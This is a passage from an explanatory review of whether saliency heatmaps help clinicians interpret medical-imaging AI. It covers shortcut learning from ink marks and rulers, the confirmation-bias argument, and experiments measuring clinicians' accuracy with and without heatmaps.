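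*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of a related limit. When features are strongly correlated, as neighbouring pixels usually are, equally good models can rank them differently. No single ranking of all the features can then be both faithful to each model and the same across models. This suggests that better software alone could not remove the poor repeatability that Arun and colleagues observed.

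Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing directly whether a model uses a feature, by changing the feature and running the model again. They calculate that for ten pixels, such as those of a small watermark, about 20,000 runs would detect a meaningful effect more than 90% of the time with no false alarms, provided that the model's score cannot change too abruptly. A developer who suspects that a model relies on a hospital tag can similarly cover the tag in many X-rays and count how often the diagnosis changes.

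## How could a heatmap feed confirmation bias?

A heatmap can be faithful to the model and still mislead the clinician who reads it. Critics of heatmaps in medicine describe this risk as confirmation bias, and their argument has four steps:

1. A heatmap shows where in the image the model found something that mattered, but not what it found.
2. The clinician therefore has to supply the missing reason.
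3. Clinicians tend to supply a reason that fits the diagnosis in front of them.
4. A heatmap can therefore make them more confident in a diagnosis without giving them evidence for it.

There is good evidence that heatmaps don't show why a model made its prediction, and that different clinicians supply different reasons. There is much less evidence that clinicians choose whatever reason suits the diagnosis, or that this makes them overconfident.

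### Where the argument comes from

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) uses two heatmaps of the same dog photograph to show that a heatmap doesn't give the reason for a model's answer. One map shows the evidence for a Siberian husky, and the other shows the evidence for a transverse flute. Someone who saw only the husky map would probably think it explained the answer, even though the flute map looks almost the same. Rudin criticises researchers for publishing only the map for the correct label, because this creates false confidence in both the heatmap method and the model.

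Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) argue in *Beware explanations from AI in health care* that post-hoc explanations produce "ersatz understanding". The rationale given need not be the actual reason for the output, so users wrongly think they understand the model better. Babic and colleagues also warn that people combine and reframe explanations into misleading stories, and compare this to medical practices that doctors adopted and later found to be useless or harmful. They accept that researchers can use such explanations to generate hypotheses, which they then test.

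Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, argue that current methods are unlikely to provide trust, transparency or protection against bias in decisions about individual patients. They would rather see models validated rigorously. Chanda and colleagues cite this article and Rudin's when they say that medical researchers often reject post-hoc methods for fear of confirmation bias. They trace the bias to the interpretability gap. *Fairness of artificial intelligence in healthcare*, a review, makes the same point about heatmaps and warns that people tend to interpret explanations favourably even when the AI is inaccurate.

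These works combine two criticisms that need different remedies. The first is that a post-hoc explanation may be false, which a more faithful heatmap would address. The second is that even a true heatmap is incomplete, and greater faithfulness does not help with this because it does not close the interpretability gap.

### Three things a dermatologist may find

Chanda and colleagues describe three situations. In each, the software diagnoses melanoma and the heatmap is warm over the lower left of the lesion.

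In the simplest case, the dermatologist looks at the highlighted area and finds a genuine melanoma feature, such as a grey pattern. She assumes that the model based its diagnosis on that pattern. She may be right, but the model could also have responded to a hair in the same area or to the darkness of the pigment. Nothing prompts her to doubt her reading, and she now believes that she and the model independently found the same sign.

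Alternatively, the highlighted area contains no recognisable feature. According to Chanda and colleagues, this leaves the dermatologist clueless about the basis of the diagnosis. That is uncomfortable but fairly safe, because she knows she lacks an explanation. However, she may keep looking until she finds a feature. Clinicians who described the same lesions in their study agreed so little about the features present that she would often find one. She would then be in the same position as the dermatologist who found a grey pattern at once.

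The hardest case is a highlighted area that contains both a genuine feature and a shortcut, such as a grey pattern beside a surgeon's ink mark. The diagnosis has some medical basis only if the model used the grey pattern rather than the ink. The heatmap looks the same either way, and a dermatologist looking for signs of melanoma will naturally notice the grey pattern.

### Ink marks and rulers

This third case is realistic because a commercial system has made this kind of mistake. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019) tested a neural network marketed in Europe as a medical device. They photographed 130 lesions (23 melanomas and 107 nevi) before and after drawing on the skin with a violet surgical marker. They also cropped the marked photographs so that only the lesion remained. The table converts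 their percentages into numbers of lesions.

| Images | Melanomas caught (of 23) | Nevi wrongly flagged (of 107) | Share of "melanoma" results that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 22 | 17 | 56% |
| Marked with ink | 23 | 58 | 28% |
| Marked, then cropped | 23 | 3 | 88% |

The model flagged 41 more harmless moles as suspected melanomas when there was ink on the skin. The lesions were the same with and without ink, so differences between patients cannot explain the change. Winkler, Fink and colleagues suspect that ink was more common in the melanoma photographs used for training. Simple gradient heatmaps helped them link the ink to the false alarms. But they already suspected the ink and could compare each marked photograph with an unmarked one of the same lesion, while a dermatologist with only one marked photograph cannot make that comparison.

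A ruler in the image, or scale bar, can have an even larger effect. In *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*, Winkler, Sies and colleagues (2021) digitally added six manufacturers' scale bars to photographs of 130 lesions. Without a scale bar, the network correctly classified 87.9% of the nevi (harmless moles) as benign. Four of the six bars reduced this to between 43.9% and 0%. With the worst one, the network classified every nevus as a melanoma. Sensitivity did not change significantly with any of the bars, so a hospital that checked only whether the system still caught melanomas would have missed the problem.

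The review *Artificial Intelligence in the Non-Invasive Detection of Melanoma* describes a similar loss of specificity when the image has large dark corners, a common artefact of dermoscopy. Small and medium corners made little difference.

In *Skin Deep Unlearning*, Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei (2021) reproduced the ink and ruler effects in their own network. The commercial network and its training data are proprietary, so they took 35,574 public images and deliberately skewed the set. For the ink experiment, they removed the marked benign lesions and added many altered copies of the marked melanomas. They then measured how often the network scored a melanoma higher than a nevus, over all possible pairs. On Winkler, Fink and colleagues' lesions, this share fell from 99.0% without ink to 90.2% with it. In a parallel ruler experiment, it fell from 99.9% to 83.1%. Because the researchers built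 the shortcuts in, the experiments show that skewed data can produce them, but not how often they arise by accident.

Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei also tried to remove the shortcuts. They added a second output to detect the ink or ruler and trained the rest of the network to make that output fail. The best versions reached 95.7% with ink and 95.8% with rulers, so some of the effect remained. Winkler, Fink and colleagues had advised dermatologists to keep ink out of the images, but Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei consider it highly unrealistic to change every dermatologist's habits.

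Ink can also mislead a network trained on data that nobody skewed on purpose. In *Global Saliency*, Pfau, Young and colleagues (2019) trained one on ordinary photographs from a collection of 12,563, sorted into seven diagnostic categories. They then took photographs with ink and replaced everything except the ink with a uniform colour. The network gave 52% of these images the same diagnosis as before, although the lesion was gone. Some of these matches may be luck, since always choosing the most common category would be right about 28% of the time. When they trained a new network on data with ink equally common in every category, it switched to "Other" for 79% of the blanked images, which is a more sensible answer.

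The network seemed to treat ink as evidence for melanoma and for seborrheic keratosis, a harmless growth, even though ink was not especially common in the melanoma photographs. It appeared in 58% of them, compared with 48% of the nevi and 74% of the basal cell carcinomas (a more common and less dangerous skin cancer). Pfau and colleagues propose that this happens because ink resembles skin pigment, but they have not confirmed it. If they are right, a developer cannot rule out an ink shortcut just by counting how often ink occurs with each diagnosis.

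Pfau and colleagues added up the heat on the ink across many photographs and found that, for diagnoses other than melanoma and seborrheic keratosis, accuracy was lower where the heatmaps put more weight on the ink. Only some combinations of heatmap method and way of adding up the heat predicted errors. A developer can use such a comparison to find a shortcut, but a dermatologist cannot use it to determine whether the ink or the grey pattern produced a particular patient's diagnosis.

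### How much does a heatmap leave open?

The first step of the argument holds for Grad-CAM, which adds feature maps together and so does not show which of them contributed. Even a highlighted area with only one visible structure does not fully explain the model's output, because the model may have used the structure's colour, shape or edge sharpness.

Location can still be informative. Rudin accepts that heatmaps can show which parts of an image a classifier ignores. If all the heat lies on a ruler at the edge of the photograph, a dermatologist has good reason to distrust the result. However, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues found that some heatmaps also highlight a conspicuous tag that the model ignores. It is hardest to infer what the model used from the location alone when the highlighted area is large or contains several things that could matter.

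Rudin's husky example also applies to some methods more than others. It used attention maps, whereas Grad-CAM can produce quite different maps for different diagnoses. In the earlier four-cell Grad-CAM example, a nevus score with the opposite weights would produce a map that is warm on the right instead of the left. Clinicians could therefore ask to see the maps for both diagnoses. If the maps are nearly identical, neither explains why the model chose one diagnosis over the other. If they differ, they show which areas favour which diagnosis, but not what the model found there.

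### What radiologists see in a highlighted area

If a heatmap made the reason for the AI's output obvious, different experts would describe the highlighted area in the same way. Gandomkar, Khong and colleagues (2022), in *Using Occlusion-Based Saliency Maps to Explain an Artificial Intelligence Tool*, tested this with 36 radiologists at a conference. They used 20 lung scans, 10 with cancer and 10 benign, and the AI had misclassified five of the 20. On one slice of each scan, the radiologists marked the areas that an occlusion-based heatmap highlighted and described them in the words they would use in a report.

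Gandomkar and colleagues grouped the 1,009 descriptions into 41 areas. The radiologists who had marked an area all agreed on its main label, such as "nodule" or "vessel", in only five of the 41 (12%). If some call an area a vessel and others a nodule, they cannot all be right about what the AI responded to. This supports the claim that clinicians have to supply the reason themselves and do not all supply the same one.

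The 12% figure overstates the disagreement because it counts only unanimous agreement. Each area had about 25 descriptions on average. If every radiologist independently had a 95% chance of choosing the usual label, all 25 would agree only 28% of the time. Average agreement ranged from 50% for cancers the AI missed to 72% for benign scans it classified correctly. Agreement was almost perfect for several blood vessels and for an area near the ribs and diaphragm.

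The radiologists may also have disagreed more because they could not scroll through neighbouring slices, as they normally do to distinguish a round nodule from a vessel cut across. The study had no condition without heatmaps, so they might have disagreed just as much about areas without highlighting. The result is therefore evidence that a heatmap does not settle what an area contains, but not that it causes the disagreement. Disagreement is also different from bias, because radiologists could describe an area in different ways without any of them favouring the diagnosis they expected.

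### Do clinicians choose the reason that fits?

The argument is ambiguous here because "the diagnosis in front of them" could be the clinician's own or the software's. Choosing a reason to fit the clinician's own diagnosis would be a sign of confirmation bias, while choosing one to fit the software's would be closer to automation bias. When the clinician and the software agree from the start, an observer can't distinguish the two biases.

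In Gandomkar and colleagues' study, the radiologists knew the AI's diagnosis, so the study provides a limited test of whether that diagnosis influences what radiologists see. They used terms that suggest cancer, such as "spiculated" (with spikes at the edge) and "lobulated", significantly more often for benign scans that the AI had called malignant than for those it had called benign. The AI's diagnosis may have influenced their descriptions, but the scans it misclassified may also have looked more like cancer, which would explain the AI's errors too.

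A better comparison is between scans that received the same verdict from the AI. The AI called two of the cancers benign, and radiologists described these as irregular or spiculated significantly more often than the benign scans it classified correctly. Among the scans the AI called malignant, they used "solid" and "circumscribed", which suggest a harmless nodule, more often for the benign ones. So the radiologists' descriptions partly followed the image, not just the verdict. With only five misclassified scans and more than a dozen terms to compare, some of these differences could be due to chance.

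Chanda and colleagues' study hints that clinicians trust a system more when its reasons match their own. Among cases where they and the system agreed on the diagnosis, clinicians trusted it slightly more when its stated features overlapped with the ones they had chosen before seeing any AI output. The correlation was only 0.087, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. When clinicians saw the diagnosis without an explanation, the correlation was consistent with zero (−0.05).

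Confirmation bias would produce this correlation, but the clinicians' response could also be sensible. If a dermatologist has good reasons for a diagnosis, a system that gives the same reasons is more likely to be sound. Chanda and colleagues also found that average trust was 7.55 when clinicians agreed with the system's diagnosis and 4.8 when they disagreed, which is ambiguous in the same way. Because the system named its features, the clinicians did not have to supply the reasons themselves. The correlation therefore shows how people respond to reasons that match their own, but not whether they invent matching reasons for a heatmap.

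### When would more confidence be justified?

The last step of the argument is that a heatmap raises confidence without adding evidence. Whether it adds evidence depends on how often convincing heatmaps accompany correct and incorrect diagnoses. Bayes' rule, which describes how new evidence should change a belief, gives

odds after seeing the map = odds before × (share of correct diagnoses with a convincing map ÷ share of wrong diagnoses with a convincing map)

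Suppose a dermatologist thinks the software's diagnosis has a 70% chance of being correct, which is odds of 7 to 3. The heatmap then highlights an area with a melanoma feature. If this happens for 90% of correct diagnoses and 90% of wrong ones, the ratio of the two rates is 1 and she should stay at 70%. If it happens for 90% of correct diagnoses and 60% of wrong ones, the ratio is 1.5, so her odds should rise to 10.5 to 3, or about 78%. Confirmation bias lowers this ratio by making more of the wrong diagnoses look convincing. If she can find a suitable feature in almost any highlighted area, the ratio will be close to 1 for her, even if a more sceptical reader could have learned something from the heatmap.

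Chapagai and colleagues' results at their training hospital suggest that the ratio can be close to 1, although their automatic score does not measure what a radiologist would find convincing.

There is less evidence on whether heatmaps raise confidence. In Chanda and colleagues' study, clinicians became more confident when they saw explanations, but not significantly more accurate. Those explanations combined named features with outlined regions, so the result is weak evidence about heatmaps alone. Two reviews from 2026 still describe the danger as a possibility. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* warns of an "illusion of interpretability" when a map agrees with clinical intuition, which may increase misplaced trust. *Augmentation or erosion?* argues that a persuasive explanation may raise trust without helping clinicians recognise wrong output, which would then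 reinforce automation bias.

### An experiment that could isolate confirmation bias

Direct evidence is limited partly because confirmation bias, automation bias and anchoring (the tendency to stay too close to a first estimate) can all produce the same wrong answer. A dermatologist who accepts a wrong "benign" may have found a reassuring pattern in the heatmap, deferred to the software or never reconsidered her own first opinion.

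To separate the three tendencies, researchers would need to record each reader's opinion, including the diagnosis, confidence and features seen, before showing any AI output. A computer would then choose at random whether to show advice that agrees or disagrees with that opinion. The choice has to be random because a real AI and a human reader tend to fail on the same difficult images. Some of the advice would be wrong, so researchers would have to use stored images with known diagnoses and tell readers about the deception afterwards.

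Each piece of advice would come with no heatmap, a real one or a sham one. The sham should highlight a believable part of the lesion that the model does not use, because readers would recognize a sham that highlighted the background. The researchers could check that the model does not use that part by covering it and confirming that the score hardly changes. Another group of readers would look at the images a second time without any AI, to show how often people change their minds anyway.

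The table gives invented results for wrong advice. The figures show how much readers' confidence in the advised diagnosis rises on a 10-point scale.

| Wrong advice | No heatmap | Sham heatmap | Added by the heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the reader's first opinion | 0.4 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| Contradicts the reader's first opinion | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

Anchoring and ordinary deference to the software also occur without a heatmap, so subtracting the first column from the second removes most of their influence. A sham heatmap contains no information about how the model reached its output, yet here it adds 0.7 points when the advice matches the reader's earlier opinion and only 0.1 when it doesn't. The difference of 0.6 would be evidence of confirmation bias. If the sham heatmap added 0.7 in both rows, it would be making readers defer more to the software regardless of their earlier opinion,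 which is automation bias. Results with the real heatmaps would show whether genuine information about the model helps readers resist wrong advice. Readers who already agree with the advice may start near the top of the scale, with little room to become more confident, so the study should use images that leave most readers unsure.

A simpler experiment could test whether people invent reasons to suit a verdict. Two groups would see the same lesion with the same highlighted area, but one would read the verdict "melanoma" and the other "nevus". Both would write down what they thought the software had found there. Since the image and the heatmap are identical, any systematic difference between the groups' answers must come from the verdict.

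Chanda and colleagues' study has several of the necessary parts: a recorded first opinion with reasons, some wrong advice, and a phase that showed the AI's diagnosis without an explanation. But it has no sham explanations, and the advice was not random. Gandomkar and colleagues included wrong advice but recorded no first opinion and had no condition without a heatmap. They recommend a study in which radiologists label areas before and after they learn what the AI highlighted. That would measure how much the AI's output changes a radiologist's labels, but without sham heatmaps and random verdicts it could not show which bias was responsible.

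## What happens when clinicians are shown heatmaps?

Most experiments with clinicians test whether they diagnose more accurately when they see a heatmap, but don't isolate confirmation bias. So far, seeing the AI's answer has usually changed accuracy more than seeing the heatmap has. Heatmaps have rarely stopped clinicians from following wrong AI advice, but there is only limited evidence that they make over-reliance worse.

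### Biased models and 457 hospital clinicians

The largest experiment tested whether heatmaps can protect clinicians from a bad model. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, US regulators had called for transparent AI models so that clinicians could review the logic behind a result. Heatmaps are a common attempt to show that logic.

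Each clinician reviewed online cases of acute respiratory failure, with symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause. They assessed the first two cases without AI, as a baseline, and the next six with an AI model's ratings. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heatmaps with these ratings and the other 231 to see the ratings alone.

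The ratings came from a normal model in three of the six AI cases and from a model the researchers had deliberately biased in the other three. One biased model, for example, rated pneumonia as likely whenever the patient was 80 or older. The table shows how accuracy changed from the baseline of 73.0%. The 95% confidence interval is the range of changes that fit the data reasonably well.

| AI model | Explanation | Change in percentage points | 95% confidence interval | Resulting accuracy |
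|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | None | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 | 75.9% |
| Normal | Heatmap | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 | 77.4% |
| Biased | None | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 | 61.7% |
| Biased | Heatmap | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 | 63.9% |

With the biased models, clinicians who saw heatmaps did 2.3 points better than those who did not, but the confidence interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so the difference could be due to chance. The best estimate is that the heatmaps undid about a fifth of the damage, though they may have undone almost two-thirds of it or none. The extra 1.5 points with the normal model could also easily be due to chance.

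The Hospitalist reports that most of the damage was a loss of specificity. Clinicians accepted diagnoses of diseases the patients did not have, and the heatmaps did little to prevent this.

### Why irrelevant regions did not warn the clinicians

The researchers had tried to make the biased models easy to spot. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the heatmaps focused entirely on areas unrelated to the disease, and that the team had expected clinicians to notice. In one example, a model that had really learned to predict age highlighted features outside the lungs, such as bone density. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia, which the patient did not have.

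A heatmap like this helps a clinician only if she takes several steps. She has to know that the colours mark what influenced the model, not where the disease is, and notice that the marked bones are no evidence of pneumonia. She then has to conclude that the rating is worthless for this patient and return to her own reading of the case. The experiment did not show which of these steps failed. Jabbour commented that clinicians have to understand both the explanation itself and what it communicates.

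The interpretability gap may also have played a part, since clinicians cannot tell from a patch of colour over the bones that the model was estimating age. But they did not need to know this to reject the rating, because the highlighted location was enough to discredit it.

Clinicians with more experience of heatmaps might have another reason to ignore an odd one. They may have seen many odd heatmaps beside correct diagnoses, so they don't take every one as a sign of error. In Chapagai and colleagues' tests on chest X-rays, the brightest point of a Grad-CAM map often missed the abnormality even though the finding was present.

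The setting and the choice of participants may also have affected the results. The Hospitalist notes that this was an online survey, that the participants were younger than average, and that other kinds of clinician might understand the explanations better. Radiologists are the obvious candidates, since interpreting images is their job.

### Radiologists and wrong advice on mammograms

*The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, 2023) found that radiologists also followed wrong advice. In the experiment, 92 radiologists each examined 15 mammograms and scored both breasts on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks, for a total of 2,760 decisions. They believed that a real AI was giving them one suggestion per breast, but the researchers had written the suggestions and made 8 of the 30 wrong.

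The radiologists gave the correct score 78% of the time when the AI's suggested score was correct and 28% of the time when it was wrong. Their errors also resembled the AI's in size and direction. If the suggested score was too high, theirs tended to be too high as well.

The 50-point gap combines the harm of wrong advice with the benefit of correct advice. The breasts with wrong suggestions may also have been harder to score, which would widen the gap.

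One study compared three groups of radiologists to test the value of explanations. One group saw only the AI's suggestions, another could also open a heatmap, and the third could open a heatmap and a chart of case features, such as the shape and margin of a mass. The groups' errors did not differ significantly. Radiologists opened the heatmap in 83% of the cases where they could, so they had not simply ignored it. Most often they looked at it before the AI's suggestion. But they looked at the chart for more than two seconds in only 9% of cases.

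A senior radiologist, not a model, drew these heatmaps over the areas most likely to look abnormal, so they could not have revealed that a model was using the wrong evidence. They resemble the sham heatmaps that a test of confirmation bias would need, and they did not noticeably increase or reduce the radiologists' errors. However, the study split its 92 radiologists into seven groups, four of which tested attitudes to AI instead of explanations, so a moderate effect could easily have gone unnoticed.

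A suggested score can mislead radiologists even without a heatmap. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested scores, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the product seem credible, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists scored 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

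This susceptibility is not specific to AI. The same review describes another experiment in which identical wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether researchers attributed it to an AI system or to a human expert.

### Where physicians look when the advice is unsafe

Accuracy figures do not show whether clinicians used an explanation. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* points out that, for AI advice in general, a person's decision to accept the advice does not show whether they went back to the original evidence. Eye-tracking can help by recording where people look.

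Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, put 19 intensive-care physicians in a simulated hospital room with a mannequin as the patient. The physicians chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure to treat sepsis. They then saw a safe or unsafe AI recommendation on a screen and could change their doses. The screen also showed four kinds of explanation, none of which was a heatmap. They included similar cases from the training data and the importance of different patient features.

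The physicians made an average of 962 eye fixations on the AI screen when the recommendation was unsafe and 704 when it was safe. Almost all of the extra attention went to the recommendation itself. Each explanation received an average of 94 fixations in the unsafe scenarios and 75 in the safe ones, but the study was small and this difference may be due to chance. The physicians' ratings of an explanation's usefulness did not correlate with how much they had looked at it.

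*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* similarly found that physicians rejected unsafe recommendations more often than safe ones, though they did not reject every unsafe one, and that they looked no more at the explanations when the advice was unsafe. In these simulations, physicians may have been able to recognise unsafe advice from the recommendation alone, because they could compare the suggested dose with the one they had just chosen, and a dangerous dose stands out. A clinician reading an X-ray may get no such warning, because "pneumonia" is an ordinary diagnosis even when it is wrong.

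*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without AI and 39% with it. The sample was small and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors, but the result suggests that a missing mark can also mislead readers. A heatmap that fails to highlight a tumour might have the same effect, though this study did not test heatmaps.

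### How much a heatmap adds to the AI's answer

The clearest way to isolate the effect of a heatmap is to add it to an AI diagnosis that clinicians have already seen. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) describes one such experiment by Jin, Fatehi and colleagues. Thirty-five neurosurgeons graded brain tumours on 25 MRI scans, first without AI, then with the AI's prediction, and then with the prediction and a SmoothGrad heatmap.

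The surgeons' accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's prediction, and to 88.5% when they also saw the heatmap. If every surgeon read every scan, the prediction added about 46 correct readings out of 875 and the heatmap about 7. The heatmap's contribution was not statistically significant, and 31% of the changes surgeons made after seeing it were incorrect. Surgeons always saw the heatmap last, so part of this small gain may have come from looking at the scan a third time.

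Sümer, Huber and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, avoided this problem by using separate groups. They asked 31 medical geneticists to decide whether the person in each of 18 photographs had one of five genetic syndromes or none. The geneticists answered first without help and then after seeing the AI's predictions, which were wrong for six photographs. Thirteen of the geneticists also saw a heatmap and relevance scores for the eyes, nose and mouth with each prediction.

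When the AI was right, the geneticists' accuracy rose by 19.0 points without heatmaps and 14.6 points with them, a difference that was not significant. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy fell by 21.3 points without heatmaps and 20.5 points with them.

The table separates the effect of the AI's answer from the further effect of the heatmap, in percentage points. None of the heatmap effects is clearly distinguishable from chance.

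| Task | Effect of the AI's answer | Further effect of the heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Respiratory failure, normal model | +2.9 | +1.5 |
| Respiratory failure, biased models | −11.3 | +2.3 |
| Brain tumours | +5.2 | +0.8 |
| Genetic syndromes, AI correct | +19.0 | −4.4 |
| Genetic syndromes, AI wrong | −21.3 | +0.8 |

In the two rows where the advice was biased or wrong, the AI's answer accounts for all of the lost accuracy, so removing the heatmaps would not have solved the problem. But this does not mean the heatmaps were safe, because they failed to restore most of that accuracy.

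The geneticists' confidence is some evidence against the fear that heatmaps make clinicians surer of wrong diagnoses. When the AI was right, their confidence rose by 0.41 with heatmaps and 0.30 without, on a scale from −2 to +2. When it was wrong, their confidence fell by 0.15 with heatmaps and 0.06 without. These differences are slight and the groups were small. The geneticists who saw heatmaps made about as many mistakes as the others, so any extra doubt did not lead them to better answers.

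Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, showed 94 radiographers and radiography students the heatmap before the AI's answer. The participants examined X-rays of arms and hands for abnormalities, and the AI was right about only 12 of the 21 examinations. Its feedback improved accuracy except when the AI was wrong or when students examined X-rays that showed an abnormality. Participants remained vulnerable to the AI's errors even when they saw the heatmap first.

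Clinicians may also disregard the whole system. Ud Din and colleagues report that Carlile, Hurt and colleagues gave 45 emergency physicians AI predictions and Grad-CAM heatmaps during their normal work, for the chest X-rays of patients with suspected COVID-19. The model was accurate, but the physicians did not change their diagnoses. The result suggests that gains in a reader study may disappear in a busy department, but it is not specific evidence against heatmaps, since the predictions had no effect either.

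### Experiments in which heatmaps helped or harmed

Most of the results above show no clear benefit from heatmaps, and few experiments have found harm, meaning a worse diagnosis than with the same AI answer and no heatmap. A heatmap that doesn't change accuracy only takes a few seconds of the clinician's time.

Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak gave 28 clinicians increasingly detailed AI output for breast cancer diagnosis, from confidence scores to maps of the tumour's location and then to maps with further detail. Ud Din and colleagues rate the study as having a low risk of bias. The clinicians were less accurate with the detailed explanations than with the simplest AI output. They also found the detailed versions harder to understand, although their trust in the system did not change. Information overload may explain these results better than confirmation bias does.

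*Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists' performance in BI-RADS 4 classification* (Jungmann, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2023) found that radiologists classified suspicious breast lesions 2.8% more accurately when they saw a heatmap together with the AI's degree of certainty. The heatmap alone did not improve accuracy. It mainly highlighted the border between the tumour and the surrounding tissue, which the radiologists, who were looking at the lesion itself, found unintuitive at first. The AI's degree of certainty had the most influence on whether they changed their diagnosis. The study had only four readers, so the size of the gain is very uncertain.

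The design of the heatmap may also matter. Ud Din and colleagues describe an experiment by Famiglini, Campagner and colleagues in which 16 readers were more accurate with heatmaps of lower-level features in traditional colours than with heatmaps of higher-level features. They also mention a system for grading narrowed neck arteries on ultrasound, which used Grad-CAM and significantly improved diagnosis at three hospitals. The improvement was over unaided diagnosis, so the effect of the heatmaps can't be separated from that of the rest of the system.

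### Heatmaps compared with written explanations

Written explanations can name what the model found, so they might help close the interpretability gap. *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) tested them against heatmaps with 85 doctors and medical students. All had training in reading chest X-rays, but the study did not target specialist radiologists. Each participant saw 80 X-rays, each with a finding suggested by the AI, such as pneumonia, and judged whether the finding was present.

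The AI's suggestion came alone for 20 of the X-rays, with a Grad-CAM heatmap for another 20, with a written explanation for another 20, and with both for another 20. The AI was right 70% of the time. A network trained on real radiology reports generated the written explanations, which could describe details such as the location and size of an abnormality.

Three radiologists also rated how clinically correct each explanation was, on a scale from 1 to 7. These ratings do not measure faithfulness, and they are separate from whether the AI's suggestion was right. In one case, the AI wrongly suggested bleeding in the lungs but gave explanations that the radiologists rated highly, and participants tended to agree with the error. Kayser and colleagues distinguish four situations:

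| | AI suggestion is wrong | AI suggestion is right |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation is mostly incorrect | Helps the clinician spot the error | Makes the clinician doubt a correct suggestion |
| Explanation is mostly correct | Makes the error convincing | Supports the correct suggestion |

Average accuracy across all cases did not differ significantly between the four kinds of output. But when the AI was wrong, participants with written explanations were 6.2 points less accurate than those with heatmaps and 7.3 points less accurate than those with both. When the text was mostly correct but the AI's suggestion was wrong, participants were 10.1 points more likely to agree with the AI than when they saw no explanation. The comparison group also received AI suggestions, so the explanation itself caused the over-reliance.

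Kayser and colleagues suggest that assertive, human-sounding language may make people trust the AI too much. Participants preferred written explanations to heatmaps, even though the written explanations misled them more.

With heatmaps, accuracy was 4.9 points lower when the heatmap's correctness did not match the AI's, meaning that a good heatmap accompanied a wrong suggestion or a poor heatmap accompanied a right one. When they did match, accuracy was highest with both a heatmap and text. It was 6.3 points higher than with no explanation and 4.5 points higher than with a heatmap alone, which implies that the heatmap alone added only about 1.8 points. A clinician who sees both can check whether the text describes something in the highlighted area, and if it doesn't, that is a useful warning.

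These results help explain why so many experiments find no average effect. A heatmap helps if it looks right when the AI is right and wrong when the AI is wrong. Chapagai and colleagues found almost no such relationship in a chest X-ray model at the hospital where it was trained, at least by their automatic measure. When the relationship is that weak, the cases where heatmaps help and those where they mislead would tend to cancel out.

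Participants also spent longer on X-rays that came with an explanation. They averaged 36.0 seconds per X-ray without one, 39.6 with a heatmap, 42.8 with text and 43.1 with both.

### Accuracy and safety across 51 studies

The most recent overview is the systematic review by Ud Din and colleagues, who searched five databases up to November 2025. They found 51 studies in which people evaluated explanations of medical imaging AI. Of these, 37 tested methods that score the importance of parts of the input, such as heatmaps.

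Of the 34 studies that explicitly measured diagnostic decisions, 23 reported a positive effect, six mixed results, four no effect and one a negative effect. These counts probably exaggerate the value of explanations, because a study can appear positive if AI with an explanation beats no AI. For example, the review cites the neurosurgeons' rise from 82.5% to 88.5% as a positive effect, although almost all of the gain came from the AI's prediction.

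Only six studies explicitly tested whether explanations reduce the risk that clinicians accept wrong AI output. Two found a benefit, though in neither case from heatmaps. Two found a negative effect, one had mixed results and one found no effect.

One of the two negative results came from Rezaeian and colleagues' experiment on breast cancer. In the other, by Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues, ten clinicians followed 86% of the AI's predictions even in cases it had misclassified. This is worrying over-reliance, but the clinicians might have followed the predictions just as often without explanations.

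In the study with mixed results, six clinicians became more confident in both correct and incorrect predictions. They were shown explanations that used typical examples and scores for named attributes, so the risk of increasing confidence in incorrect predictions is not limited to heatmaps. In the study that found no effect, adding coloured heatmaps to AI predictions did not improve the accuracy of 16 orthopaedists.

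The evidence behind these counts is weak. About two-thirds of the studies (33 of 51) had ten participants or fewer. Ud Din and colleagues rated only eight studies as having a low risk of bias, though they automatically rated any study with fewer than ten participants as high-risk. None of the studies measured whether patients did better, and their tasks and measures differed too much for the researchers to combine the results statistically.

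The review also omits some of the most informative experiments, including those by Jabbour and colleagues and by Kayser and colleagues. Jabbour and colleagues' study alone had 457 clinicians, while the 51 studies in the review had 861 participants in total. The review excluded the study of 92 radiologists because a person had drawn the heatmaps. These three experiments also found no significant overall advantage of heatmaps over AI advice alone, so including them would have strengthened the review's doubts.

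### Similar cases and counterfactual images

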